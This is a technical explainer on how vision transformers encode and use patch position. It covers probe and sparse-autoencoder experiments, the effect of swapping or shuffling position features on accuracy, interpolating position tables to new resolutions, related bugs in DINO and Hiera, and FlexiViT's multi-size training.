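To test whether a trained model uses its position information, researchers change that information inside the model, without changing the image or the weights, and measure the effect on the output. They also need to compare this effect with that of a similar edit that leaves position information intact, since almost any disturbance lowers accuracy a little.

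### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property, such as a patch's row, from a model's internal vectors while the model's own weights stay fixed. An accurate probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a probe could partly estimate how far away things in a photograph were even from an untrained vision transformer with random weights. The error was only 23% lower with a trained transformer. Position embeddings probably help such a probe because things near the bottom of a photograph are usually closer to the camera than things near the top.

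A probe's success at identifying exact position is especially weak evidence of a grid. A Base model has 196 positions and vectors of 768 numbers, which gives a linear probe enough dimensions to tell the positions apart however their embeddings are arranged. Mannes and colleagues demonstrated this by shuffling the learned position tables of four trained models. Nearby patches no longer had similar internal vectors and the SSDC fell to about 0, but a probe still identified the exact position of at least 99.9% of patches.

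A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each internal vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Many features respond to something recognisable. Researchers can change the weight of one feature and put the edited vector back into the model. Mannes and colleagues gave each autoencoder 3,840 features, of which at most 64 could be active in any one vector, and trained it on vectors from 20,000 ImageNet images, taken after the first two of the model's 12 layers.

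### Features for rows and columns

The four models are Base models with 14 by 14 grids. Three learned from labelled images. The supervised model was first trained on ImageNet-21k, while AugReg and SAM (short for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method) were trained only on ImageNet. The fourth model, DINO, learned from unlabelled images.

For each of the 196 positions, Mannes and colleagues picked the feature most selective for a row and the one most selective for a column. Many positions shared the same features, so out of a possible 392 there were only 20 different ones in the supervised model and 18 to 24 in the others.

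Ten of the supervised model's features respond to rows and ten to columns. Nine in each group cover a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together these bands tile the grid in order. The patch in row 1, column 5 therefore activates one feature for its row band and another for its column band. The bands stay in the same place across photographs, even when a photograph's patches are shuffled. The search assigns features to every position, which guarantees complete coverage, so the informative results are the small number of features needed and the order of their bands. The patterns in the other models are slightly less regular. For example, one of SAM's row features also responds to a second, distant row.

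Mannes and colleagues then set these features to zero and trained new probes on the edited vectors. For the row and column probes, they report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Row R², row features removed | Column R², column features removed | Exact position, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 to 0.52 | 0.99 to 0.71 | 99.7% to 22.9% |
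| DINO | 0.98 to 0.14 | 0.95 to 0.13 | 82.1% to 4.3% |
| AugReg | 0.99 to 0.45 | 0.98 to 0.56 | nearly 100% to 29.3% |
| SAM | 0.97 to 0.43 | 0.97 to 0.27 | 100% to 11.3% |

Removing one axis's features lowered the other axis's R² by at most about 0.06. Removing the same number of random features hardly changed any of the results. In the supervised model, the exact-position probe still reached 95.9% with 4 position features removed, but only 60.5% with 8 removed.

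The lost information did not come back in later layers. This makes sense, because these models add the position embeddings only once, before the first layer.

### What the features miss

An autoencoder reproduces a model's vectors imperfectly, and in these four models it missed 11 to 14% of the vectors' variance. Mannes and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the missing part added back, so that only the position features differed from the original vectors. The exact-position probe recovered to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model.

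A good deal of position information therefore lies outside the 20 or so features. But the SSDC stayed at 0.25 or below, compared with 0.47 to 0.76 in the intact models. The remaining information mostly distinguishes positions without making neighbouring patches similar, much like a shuffled position table.

### Moving positions between patches

The same edits show whether the models use these features to classify images. For comparison, Mannes and colleagues also removed random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the position features. Random features without this matching are a poor comparison because a typical feature is active on fewer than 0.5% of patches, while the position features are active on 14 to 31%.

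They also replaced the position features' values with those from the same patch of another image, which leaves the indicated position unchanged. In a second test, they took the values from a different patch of the same image, so each patch carries the wrong position. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the three models that have a classifier. Wherever they edited features, they added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

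| Edit | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Matched random features removed | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |
| Position features removed | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Swapped with same patch, other image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Swapped with other patch, same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Entire position table shuffled | 28.5% | 29.7% | 23.1% |

Swapping the values of the row and column features between patches of the same image lowers accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than swapping them between images. Both swaps insert realistic values, so the difference must come from the positions those values indicate. This is the strongest evidence that the models use these features. The features were also chosen only for where they respond on the grid, not for their effect on accuracy.

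In the last row of the table, the model is in effect classifying a photograph cut into 196 squares and put back together in the wrong order. By the symmetry argument for renumbering patches, shuffling the position embeddings has the same effect on the classifier as keeping them in order and shuffling the patches of the photograph.

These losses measure how much a finished model depends on position, which can be far more than the task requires. Models trained without position embeddings lose much less. A model trained with them learns to rely on them, and wrong positions also conflict with the image content.

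### Models with rotary embeddings

Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features in models with rotary position embeddings, but they could still separate the axes by switching off the rotations set by row or by column. When they switched off the row rotations, the accuracy of a probe for the row fell to chance, while that of a probe for the column stayed within about 7 points of its original value.

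A rotary model applies its rotations in every layer, so later layers can rebuild lost position information. When the researchers switched off all rotations in the first six layers, the remaining layers recovered 50 to 71% of the spatial structure.

One model in the study has both a learned table and rotary embeddings. Switching off the rotations cut its ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, yet a probe then identified the exact position of 88.6% of patches, slightly more than the 85.1% in the intact model. A probe can therefore mislead, because position may be easy to read from the vectors even when the classifier no longer works properly.

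### Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of position embedding in models that answer questions about images. Gemma 3's image encoder adds position embeddings from a learned table, while Qwen2-VL's uses rotary embeddings. The test images showed three coloured squares in a horizontal or vertical line. For the horizontal images, the researchers trained a probe to label each patch of a square as left, middle or right, then applied it to the background patches as well.

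In Gemma 3, the probe was 100% accurate before the first attention layer. It also gave background patches in the same column as a square an average probability of 0.90 for that square's label, compared with 0.20 for patches elsewhere. In Qwen2-VL, the probe's accuracy was at chance (29%) before the first layer, and background patches showed no pattern. Accuracy reached 91% after five layers and 100% after ten, and similar vertical strips of background patches appeared over those layers. The results were much the same for vertical lines of squares, except that the strips were horizontal.

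The strips in Gemma 3 are better evidence for a row-and-column layout than the results of an ordinary position probe. The Gemma 3 probe was trained only on patches from the squares, with none from the rows above and below. Its labels could extend along whole columns only if patches in the same column shared a component that changes little from row to row. This fits embeddings that are the sum of a row vector and a column vector.

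The probe in Gemma 3 also depended on a patch's absolute position in the image. Cui and colleagues shifted the line of squares so that the same position held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in the other. A probe trained on one layout was at most 10% accurate on the other at every encoder layer they report.

To test whether the models use this information, Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right strips in the encoder's output, using a second image to keep the colours in place. Qwen2-VL then answered with the colour of the square on the opposite side. Swapping only the patches that contained the squares didn't reliably change the answer, so the background patches matter too. In Gemma 3, this kind of edit worked for horizontal lines of squares but not for vertical ones. So although Gemma 3's vectors contain both coordinates, the evidence that it uses them is clearer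 for horizontal position than for vertical.

Strengthening the position signal also helped with ordinary photographs. When Cui and colleagues added the probe's directions to Gemma 3's image vectors, the model corrected 40% of its earlier mistakes about where objects were, compared with 10% when they added random directions. These figures use the best strength for each question, chosen in hindsight. With one strength for all questions, the corrections fell to 27% and 8%.

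### Matching two views of a scene

Classifying images and answering questions about left and right both depend on where things are. Other tasks may need only a consistent label for each position. *Geometry without Position?* (Shi, Birsak and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference in 14 models by changing the position information without retraining.

One experiment used 370 pairs of images that show the same scene from two slightly different viewpoints. The researchers matched each point in the left image to the point in the same row of the right image with the most similar internal vectors, then measured how many pixels the match was from the correct position. The table shows the average error for four models with learned position embeddings.

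| Model | Table intact | Table removed | Different shuffle in each view | Same shuffle in both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 11.4 | 24.2 | 63.9 | 8.4 |
| DINOv2 | 12.6 | 38.1 | 65.3 | 9.9 |
| DeiT | 14.7 | 26.2 | 66.9 | 10.4 |
| CLIP | 21.4 | 53.8 | 66.8 | 19.2 |

Shuffling the position embeddings differently for each of the two views made matching much worse, but shuffling them the same way for both made it slightly better than not shuffling them. Shi and colleagues conclude that matching depends more on consistent position embeddings than on spatially correct ones.

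However, the test favours this result because most points move by less than one patch between the two views. Matching each patch to the one with the same position embedding therefore gives nearly the right answer. A larger change of viewpoint would be a harder test of whether the grid layout helps.

Removing the position embedding table from the supervised ViT raised the average cosine similarity between the vectors of patches three rows and three columns apart from 0.62 to 0.999. The model could barely distinguish one patch from another, so part of the matching error probably comes from a general breakdown, not just the loss of position information.

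In another experiment, Shi and colleagues took two overlapping crops of one photograph. The overlap contains identical pixels, but its patches receive different position embeddings in each crop. When the crops were offset by three patches, the supervised ViT's vectors for the same piece of image had an average similarity of 0.74. Giving both copies the same position embedding raised it to 0.93. Similarity also rose in most other models, but in SigLIP 2 it fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Position embeddings thus clearly affect the vectors that later stages use, which can be a drawback when the same object appears in different places.

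### The grid in deeper layers

Models differ widely in how much of the grid survives in later layers. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* reports that the grid collapses towards a curve by layer 5 of the supervised ViT-B/16, but remains a two-dimensional sheet through all 12 layers of DINOv2. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports three features in DINOv2 that are active across the whole dataset and indicate the left, right or bottom of the image. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict patch coordinates from the models' final outputs on microscope images with no natural top or bottom. The R² was 0.86 for a small DINOv2 and 0.07 for a supervised ViT, and the surviving position signal made DINOv2 worse at dividing such images into materials. But training on labels doesn't always erase the grid. Mannes and colleagues examined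 the last layer of three models trained on labels, and could identify the exact position of 8% of patches in their supervised model, 35% in AugReg and 91% in SAM.

### The plot as a coordinate system

The similarity plot can reasonably be read as a rough coordinate system for the early layers of the Base models. The position table is these models' only source of position, and the exact-position probe fell to chance when Mannes and colleagues set the table to zero. Two layers later, the models have separate features for rows and columns, and their classifications depend on these features.

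The correspondence is still indirect because the autoencoders analysed vectors that had already passed through two layers, which do more than copy the table. In DINO, for example, a probe identified the exact position of 69% of patches at the input to the first layer and 97% after two layers. The layers could therefore turn a faint pattern in the plot into a clear signal.

None of these experiments separates the effect of similarity between neighbouring embeddings from the effect of the positions they indicate. Shuffling the table destroys the similarity, but it also gives the rest of the network the wrong position for each patch. It would help to train a model with fixed random position vectors, a control that Dosovitskiy and colleagues did not include in their comparison. If row and column features still appeared after that model's second layer, this would show that the network can build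 its coordinates without any pattern in the table.

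## Stretching the grid to a new image resolution

A trained model relies on a position table that fits only one grid size. With 16-pixel patches, raising the image resolution from 224 to 384 pixels per side enlarges the grid from 14 by 14 to 24 by 24, so the model needs 576 patch position embeddings but has learned only 196.

Attention accepts any number of patches, and all patches share the same matrices. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, the paper that introduced DeiT, that only the position embeddings therefore have to change. They also explain that people change the resolution because training mostly on small images and then fine-tuning briefly on larger ones takes less time overall and gives a more accurate model.

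To fit a new resolution, Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate the old position vectors in two dimensions, according to their location in the original image. This is one of only two steps where they put in the grid by hand. Copying the old vectors into the first 196 places of a longer table would scramble them. For example, the vector for patch 20 would move from row 1, column 6 of a 14-column grid to row 0, column 20 of a 24-column grid.

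### From 196 vectors to 576

PyTorch includes a function that does this for its vision transformers. For a Base model going from 224 to 384 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Set aside the class token's vector, which has no location in the image. This leaves 196 of the table's 197 rows.
2. Arrange the 196 vectors in 14 rows of 14, in raster order. Each of the 768 numbers in the vectors now forms its own 14 by 14 picture, called a channel.
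3. Enlarge every channel to 24 by 24, just as an image editor enlarges a greyscale photograph.
4. Read the enlarged grid row by row to get a list of 576 vectors.
5. Put the class token's vector back at the front, which makes 577 rows.

The second step needs the row length, which the stored table doesn't include. The function gets it by taking the square root of the number of patches, and stops with an error if the result isn't a whole number.

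Every channel uses the same weights, so each new embedding is a weighted average of whole old embeddings. To find the weights, the software first works out where each new position falls on the old grid. One common rule, which appears in a copy of PyTorch's resizing code, Gemfury's *UpSample.h*, places new column k at

$$s=\frac{14}{24}\left(k+\frac12\right)-\frac12$$

New column 10 falls at 5.625, between old columns 5 and 6. Bilinear interpolation gives the nearer column more weight, so column 5 gets 0.375 and column 6 gets 0.625. By the same rule, new row 4 falls at 2.125, which gives old row 2 a weight of 0.875 and row 3 a weight of 0.125. Multiplying row weights by column weights gives the shares of the four surrounding embeddings:

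| | Old column 5 | Old column 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old row 2 | 0.328 | 0.547 |
| Old row 3 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Bicubic interpolation works the same way but uses four rows and four columns, so each new embedding combines 16 old ones, some with small negative weights.

The edges need separate handling. The centre of the first new patch is 8 pixels into a 384-pixel image, or 2% of the way across, while that of the first old patch was almost 4% of the way across. New column 0 therefore falls at −0.21 on the old grid, with no old column to its left. The bilinear method copies old column 0. The bicubic method repeats the edge column as padding, which gives 1.10 times column 0 minus 0.10 times column 1.

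The alternative is the align_corners setting, which PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* describes as matching up the centres of the corner cells. New column k then falls at 13k/23, so no position lies outside the old grid. PyTorch's vision transformer code uses this setting. infinity1096 (2024), in *Change align_corners to True in position encoding interpolation*, proposed it for DINOv2 as well, because padding makes the edge embeddings behave differently from the central ones. However, the setting moves the outermost positions inward by about a fifth of an old patch, so they no longer match their true place in the image. infinity1096 gives no accuracy figures for either choice.

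### What happens to the cross

Suppose each old embedding is the sum of a row vector and a column vector. Let $a_i$ be the weights on the old rows and $b_j$ the weights on the old columns. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the new embedding is

$$\sum_{i,j}a_i b_j(\mathbf{u}_i+\mathbf{v}_j)=\sum_i a_i\mathbf{u}_i+\sum_j b_j\mathbf{v}_j$$

The first part depends only on the new row, and the second only on the new column. All 24 patches in a new row share a row part, so the similarity map still shows a cross, with arms that now span 24 cells. Bicubic weights, some of which are negative, also add up to 1, so they preserve the cross. Embeddings in the product form keep that form for a similar reason, and a round spot becomes a larger round spot.

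The arms become slightly uneven. For example, if row vectors and column vectors both have length 1, with similarity 0.6 at distance 1, 0.3 at distance 2, 0.1 at distance 3 and 0 beyond, distant patches in the same row originally have similarity 0.5. After bilinear interpolation to 24 by 24, this varies between about 0.44 and 0.56, depending on how close each new row and column is to an old one.

The similarity between neighbours changes much more, because adjacent patches in the new grid are only 14/24, or about 0.58, of an old step apart. Along a single line of vectors with the similarities above, bilinear interpolation raises the similarity between neighbours from 0.6 to between 0.84 and 0.93, except at the ends.

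When a photograph is enlarged along with the grid, this stretching keeps each embedding over roughly the same part of the scene, but it changes how the embeddings of adjacent patches relate to each other. An attention head that had learned to use the position embeddings to attend one patch to the left would now attend about 1.7 patches to the left. That is the same distance across the scene, but it skips the adjacent patch. Fine-tuning gives the model a chance to adjust.

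Interpolating the table as a plain list, without the second step, would break up the grid pattern. Stretching 196 places to 576 means that each new row of 24 patches covers only about 8 places in the old list. The first patch of the second new row would get roughly the embedding of column 8 in the old top row, although it belongs at the left edge. Vertical neighbours would get embeddings from columns far apart, so the vertical arm of the cross would break up. The end of one old row would also mix with the start of the next. For example, the embedding for new patch 41, in row 1, column 17, would blend those of old patches 13 and 14, which lie on opposite sides of the image.

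### Averaging makes vectors shorter

The average of two vectors of equal length that point in different directions is shorter than either vector. For unit vectors with cosine similarity 0.6, the midpoint has squared length (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/4 = 0.8, so its length is 0.89.

Bicubic interpolation loses less. PyTorch's cubic formula gives the four vectors around a midpoint the weights −0.094, 0.594, 0.594 and −0.094. With similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at distances 1, 2 and 3, the squared length is

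$$0.723+2\,(0.241\times0.6-0.111\times0.3+0.009\times0.1)=0.947$$

The first number is the sum of the squared weights, and the other three come from pairs at distances 1, 2 and 3. The length is therefore 0.97. The negative weights help because they subtract part of what the outer vectors share with the inner ones, which allows larger weights on the inner pair.

How much length the embeddings lose depends on the pattern in the table. The lengths below are for a point midway between four old positions, when all the old embeddings have length 1. The sum and product forms use the same similarities along each axis as before.

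| Table | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of row and column vectors | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Product of row and column vectors | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated vectors, as before training | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Interpolation works only because the learned position embeddings vary smoothly across the grid. A vector shared by all positions also helps, because averaging leaves it unchanged.

The loss varies with position. When 14 columns become 24, some new columns fall almost exactly on an old one and others fall nearly halfway between two. In the one-dimensional example, lengths after bilinear interpolation rise and fall between 0.89 and 0.98 along the line, a pattern that was absent in training.

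Length matters because the model adds the position embedding to the patch's content and then rescales the total, so a shorter position embedding is a weaker signal relative to the content. Mannes's experiment with shrunken embeddings showed that a weaker signal can do harm, although it shrank them to 40% of full strength, far more than interpolation does.

Touvron and colleagues report that resizing DeiT's position embeddings with bilinear interpolation shortens the vectors. A pretrained transformer isn't adapted to such short vectors, they say, and its accuracy drops significantly without fine-tuning. They therefore used bicubic interpolation, which approximately preserves the vectors' length, and then fine-tuned the model. They don't give the size of the drop or describe a test that restores the bilinear vectors to full length. Such a test would show whether the shortening alone causes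 the drop or whether the blurring of neighbouring embeddings also contributes.

After fine-tuning, DeiT-Base gained from larger images:

| Image size | Grid | ImageNet accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 by 10 | 79.9% | 609 |
| 224 | 14 by 14 | 81.8% | 291 |
| 320 | 20 by 20 | 82.7% | 134 |
| 384 | 24 by 24 | 83.1% | 86 |

The results show that a resized table is a good enough starting point for fine-tuning. They don't isolate the quality of the interpolation, because the larger images also contain more detail. Fine-tuning fits the model to one new grid at a time, whereas *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) varies the patch size throughout training.

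Bicubic interpolation can also make vectors too long. According to PyTorch's documentation, it can overshoot and produce pixel values outside the normal range, and the same happens with position embeddings. If embeddings of length 1 form a single wave that repeats every 8 columns, the bicubic midpoint has length 1.03, which is still a smaller error than the bilinear midpoint's length of 0.92.

### Grids of the wrong size

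Some errors occur in calculating the new grid's size, before the embeddings are interpolated. An early version of DINO's code used the same enlargement factor for both axes and computed it from the total number of patches, which works only for square images. An image of 224 × 448 pixels has 14 × 28 = 392 patches, twice the original 196, so the factor is √2. Multiplying each side of the original 14 × 14 grid by √2 and rounding down gives a 19 × 19 grid, which has only 361 vectors for the 392 patches.

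A user reported the fault and suggested a separate factor for each axis, in an online discussion that the software company Lightrun has copied to its website. A second problem remained because the resizing function multiplies the old size by the factor and rounds down. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so the new grid can be a row or column short. The developer PINTO recorded a case outside DINO in which PyTorch, given a factor of 1.9999999999999998, produced 17 columns where two other programs produced 18.

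One of DINO's maintainers added another user's fix to the code. In a copy that Hugging Face hosts, the function adds 0.1 to the target number of rows and columns before computing the scaling factors. For a target of 24, the factor becomes 24.1/14, and multiplying by 14 gives about 24.1, which safely rounds down to 24. Meta kept this offset as the default in its DINOv2 code, which also checks that the resulting grid has the intended size.

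The offset also shifts the new positions slightly, because PyTorch uses the supplied factor to locate them. The last of 24 columns is sampled at 13.15 on the old grid instead of 13.21. Specifying exactly 24 rows and columns, as PyTorch's own vision transformer code does, avoids both the rounding error and the shift.

An image whose sides aren't multiples of the patch size causes a different mismatch. According to the documentation for OpenTau, a code library for robot models, a 180 by 320 image with 14-pixel patches silently loses 12 rows and 12 columns of pixels. The documented fix is to pad the image up to the next whole patch and interpolate the position-embedding table to fit.

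### Stripes from shrinking the table

Models sometimes need smaller grids too. OpenTau gives the current example of π0.6, a robot model that uses Gemma 3 on 448-pixel images with 1,024 patches. The public version of Gemma 3 takes 896-pixel images with 4,096 patches, so its 64 by 64 table has to shrink to 32 by 32. Halving each side of the grid is convenient because every new position falls exactly midway between old ones, and away from the edges every old embedding contributes equally.

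Other ratios are less even, as in DINOv2, which trains on both large and small crops of the same picture using one position table. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that the original code shrank the table from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 during training without antialiasing. Antialiasing averages over a wider area when shrinking a picture, so that each new cell takes in everything it covers.

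Without antialiasing, bicubic interpolation still reads only four old columns for each new one, and just the nearest one or two get much weight. Seven new columns can't cover 16 old ones evenly in this way. Adding up the weights that each old column contributes to all seven gives these totals for a plain bicubic resize:

| Old column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
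| Total weight | 0.34 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Columns 8 to 15 mirror these values. An even spread would give every column 7/16, or 0.44.

During training, gradients from the small crops reach the table through the same weights. If the small crops push all their position embeddings in one direction, column 3 moves almost the full amount, column 2 hardly moves and column 4 moves slightly the opposite way. Darcet and colleagues sent a uniform gradient back through the resize and got stripes of this kind.

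Darcet and colleagues noticed the problem while studying outliers, which are patches whose final vectors are extremely long. About 2% of patches in the DINOv2 model they examined were outliers, but the share was above 20% at some grid positions, and these positions formed vertical stripes. The models they trained with antialiasing did not have the stripes.

The gradient pattern is a convincing but incomplete explanation. The resize treats rows and columns alike, so by itself it should produce horizontal stripes as well as vertical ones. The explanation also covers only where the outliers appear. Darcet and colleagues attribute the outliers to the model reusing uninformative background patches to store information about the whole image, and they removed the outliers by giving the model extra tokens for that purpose.

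Two users who replied to infinity1096 looked at the position table. One, maxrohleder, had trained a Tiny model with 8-pixel patches by the original DINO method and found strange patterns in its position embeddings. Changing align_corners made little difference to how evenly the training signal spread over the table, but antialiasing made it nearly uniform. The other, JoshuaScheuplein, then compared training with and without antialiasing. The embeddings learned without it had a checkerboard pattern, while those learned with it varied smoothly and had principal components that ran from left to right and top to bottom.

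This comparison changes the one relevant setting, so it is better evidence about the position embedding table than the positions of DINOv2's outliers. It uses one group's models and data and includes no accuracy figures. Still, a fine checkerboard in a similarity plot may come from how the training code resizes the table rather than from the images.

### Tables that repeat in every window

Interpolation relies on the assumption that an embedding halfway between two positions should resemble both. This assumption fails for Hiera, a vision transformer that Meta designed for speed. *Window Attention Is Bugged* (2023) reports that Hiera's accuracy fell when the images were even slightly larger.

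Hiera divides a 224-pixel image into a grid of 56 by 56 positions. In its early layers, each position attends only to others in the same 8 by 8 window, which takes much less computation than attending to the whole image. All 49 windows share the same query, key and value matrices. The learned position embeddings repeat every 8 positions, once per window.

The repetition is much stronger in models trained by masked autoencoding, which hides most of the image and trains the model to fill it in. *Window Attention Is Bugged* suggests that this is because most windows are missing from any one training example, which encourages the model to treat every window the same way. The average cosine similarity between the windows' embeddings rose throughout masked autoencoding, and rose less in a model trained on labels.

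On a 256-pixel image, the grid grows to 64 by 64 and has 8 windows across instead of 7. Interpolation stretches the repeating pattern from 8 positions to about 9.1, but the windows remain 8 positions wide, so only the first window starts in nearly the right place in the pattern. The second starts with roughly the embedding that belongs at the end of a window, the third starts one place earlier in the pattern, and so on across the image.

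The repair replaces the single table with two smaller ones. The model repeats a window table of 8 by 8 vectors across the image, stretches a global table of 7 by 7 vectors over the whole image, and adds the two. For a larger image, it repeats the window table more times and stretches only the global table, so the repeating part stays aligned with the windows. Together, the two tables hold 113 vectors, compared with 3,136 in the original.

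A large Hiera fell from 85.6% to 85.2% on ImageNet when the fine-tuning images grew from 224 to 256 pixels. With the repair it rose from 85.7% to 86.0%. At 384 pixels, after longer pretraining, the results for four model sizes were:

| Model | Original, 224 | Original, 384 | Repaired, 224 | Repaired, 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiera-B | 84.5% | 85.0% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| Hiera-B+ | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
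| Hiera-L | 86.1% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Hiera-H | 86.9% | 86.7% | 86.8% | 87.3% |

The repair makes almost no difference at the original size but adds 0.5 to 1.0 points at 384 pixels, which suggests that the resizing causes the problem. Every model was fine-tuned, but this evidently didn't undo the misalignment.

Each small table also works on its own. With only the global table, the large model reached 85.5% at 224 pixels and 85.8% at 256, so 49 smoothly stretched vectors did nearly as well as the full repair. With only the window table, it reached 84.8% and 85.1%.

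In similarity plots, the global table has similar embeddings for nearby positions and for positions in close rows or columns, much as in an ordinary vision transformer. In the window table, the similar positions are spaced apart, in a pattern that the paper compares to a dilated convolution, a filter that skips some of its neighbours. Splitting the table thus separated the part that is safe to interpolate from the part that isn't.

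### Windows added after training

An ordinary position table can also stretch poorly if the attention changes. ViTDet, a method for finding objects in images, starts from a standard vision transformer with a 14 by 14 table and fine-tunes it on images of 1,024 pixels or more. To save computation, it restricts all but four attention layers to windows of 14 by 14 patches.

Interpolation stretches the original table of position embeddings over the whole larger image, so each window receives only part of it. In pretraining, attention always used the full table. *Window Attention Is Bugged* fixes this mismatch by copying the original table unchanged into every window, which gives each window the position embeddings of a complete small image.

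Patches in different windows then share position embeddings, so the four layers that still cover the whole image can't use those embeddings to tell the patches apart. ViTDet already used relative position embeddings in every layer, so the repair keeps them in those four layers and removes them from the rest. On COCO, a standard detection test, a large model with the repair scored 55.8 for locating objects with boxes, compared with 55.6 for the original. The time per image fell from 97 to 68 milliseconds.

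The gain in score is small because relative embeddings in every layer masked the problem. With relative embeddings in only the four full-image layers, interpolating the table gave 55.1 and copying it gave 55.8. With none, the scores were 54.6 and 55.0. Whether stretching is the right choice therefore depends not only on a clear row-and-column pattern but also on whether attention will still compare patches across the same extent of the grid as it did in training.

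## Training across resolutions and patch sizes

Developers can train a model on many grid sizes from the start instead of stretching its position table after training. Models trained this way work better at new sizes. But their code often specifies the layout of the grid, which makes a pattern in their position embeddings weaker evidence that they learned the layout from images.

### More pixels or smaller patches

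A 24 by 24 grid can come from a 384-pixel image with 16-pixel patches or from a 240-pixel image with 10-pixel patches. Both need 576 position embeddings, but a 16-pixel patch contains 768 numbers and a 10-pixel patch contains only 300. If a model was trained on 16-pixel patches, the matrix that turns patches into vectors still fits in the first case but has to change along with the position table in the second.

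The larger image can also contain more detail. Beyer and colleagues point out that changing the patch size changes only the model, while changing the image size also changes how much information the model receives. Smaller patches can still raise accuracy. A Base model reaches 85.6% on ImageNet with 8-pixel patches and 79.1% with 32-pixel patches. The two versions have almost the same number of parameters, but the one with 8-pixel patches needs about 18 times as much computation.

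A standard model works well only near the patch size it was trained on. Beyer and colleagues trained Base models on 240-pixel images from ImageNet-21k, then resized the position table and the patch matrix bilinearly to test other patch sizes:

| Patch size | Grid | Trained at 16 | Trained at 30 | FlexiViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5 by 5 | 0.0% | 14.0% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 8 by 8 | 2.4% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
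| 24 | 10 by 10 | 21.6% | 45.9% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 15 by 15 | 50.5% | 35.9% | 49.7% |
| 12 | 20 by 20 | 47.9% | 21.0% | 50.2% |
| 8 | 30 by 30 | 30.5% | 2.9% | 50.2% |

The last column shows FlexiViT, the paper's model, which nearly matches each fixed model at that model's own patch size and beats it at almost all other patch sizes.

### How FlexiViT works

At every training step, the code picks one of ten patch sizes between 8 and 48 pixels at random. All ten divide the image's 240-pixel side evenly, so the grid has between 5 and 30 patches per side. The model stores one 7 by 7 position table and one matrix for embedding 32-pixel patches. The code resizes both bilinearly to fit the chosen patch size. Gradients pass back through the resizing, so training at any patch size updates the same 49 position vectors.

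FlexiViT largely keeps this flexibility after fine-tuning at a single size. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with an 8 by 8 grid, a FlexiViT scored 81.8% on that grid and 85.3% on a 24 by 24 grid. An ordinary model fell from 82.4% to 66.7% in the same test. But FlexiViT doesn't generalize far beyond the patch sizes it was trained on, and its accuracy slowly drops with patches smaller than 8 pixels.

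Beyer and colleagues found that the size of the stored position table hardly matters. When they varied it in a plain Small model with 16-pixel patches, trained from scratch on ImageNet, the training curves stayed mostly the same. However, ImageNet classification is not a sensitive test of position, so a moderately worse table might make no visible difference.

Beyer and colleagues compared FlexiViT's internal vector for the central patch at one patch size with its vectors for all patches at another. The most similar vectors came from the same place in the image. The stretched table should contribute to this similarity, because it gives each place roughly the same position embedding at every grid size. But the same place also shows the same part of the scene, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of content.

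### Resizing the patch matrix

The fixed-size models collapse partly because of the stretched position table and partly because bilinearly resizing the patch matrix changes the size of its output. Suppose a patch is a single pixel of value x with a weight of 3, so the output is 3x. Doubling the patch's sides gives four pixels of value x, and bilinear resizing gives four weights of 3, so the output becomes 12x, four times as large as before. The position embedding keeps its length, so it becomes much weaker relative to the content.

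In this example the correct weights are 0.75 each. In general, let B be the matrix that enlarges a patch **x**, and let **w** be the old weights. The new weights should give the enlarged patch the same output as before, and

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = B(B^\top B)^{-1}\mathbf{w}$$

does this exactly, because

$$(B\mathbf{x})^\top\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{x}^\top B^\top B(B^\top B)^{-1}\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{x}^\top\mathbf{w}$$

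Beyer and colleagues call this pseudo-inverse resizing. When a patch shrinks, it loses information, so the same method gives only an approximate match.

One test compared bilinear and pseudo-inverse resizing of the patch matrix on a model with 8-pixel patches. The images and patches were enlarged together, so the grid stayed at 28 by 28 and the position table didn't change. With 16-pixel patches, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 12.8% with bilinear resizing but only to 52.3% with the pseudo-inverse. With 32-pixel patches, it was 0.0% with bilinear resizing and 52.4% with the pseudo-inverse. Resizing the patch matrix badly can therefore destroy a model's accuracy on its own, so the scores of the fixed-size models don't show how much of the damage comes from the position table.

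Another experiment changes the grid without resizing the patch matrix. Every patch is 32 pixels wide, but the code cuts patches at shorter intervals, so they overlap and form a larger grid. A model trained with random intervals reached 51.7% on its largest grid, compared with 52.0% for the version trained with random patch sizes. Resizing the position table during training evidently works well on its own.

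### What resizing builds in

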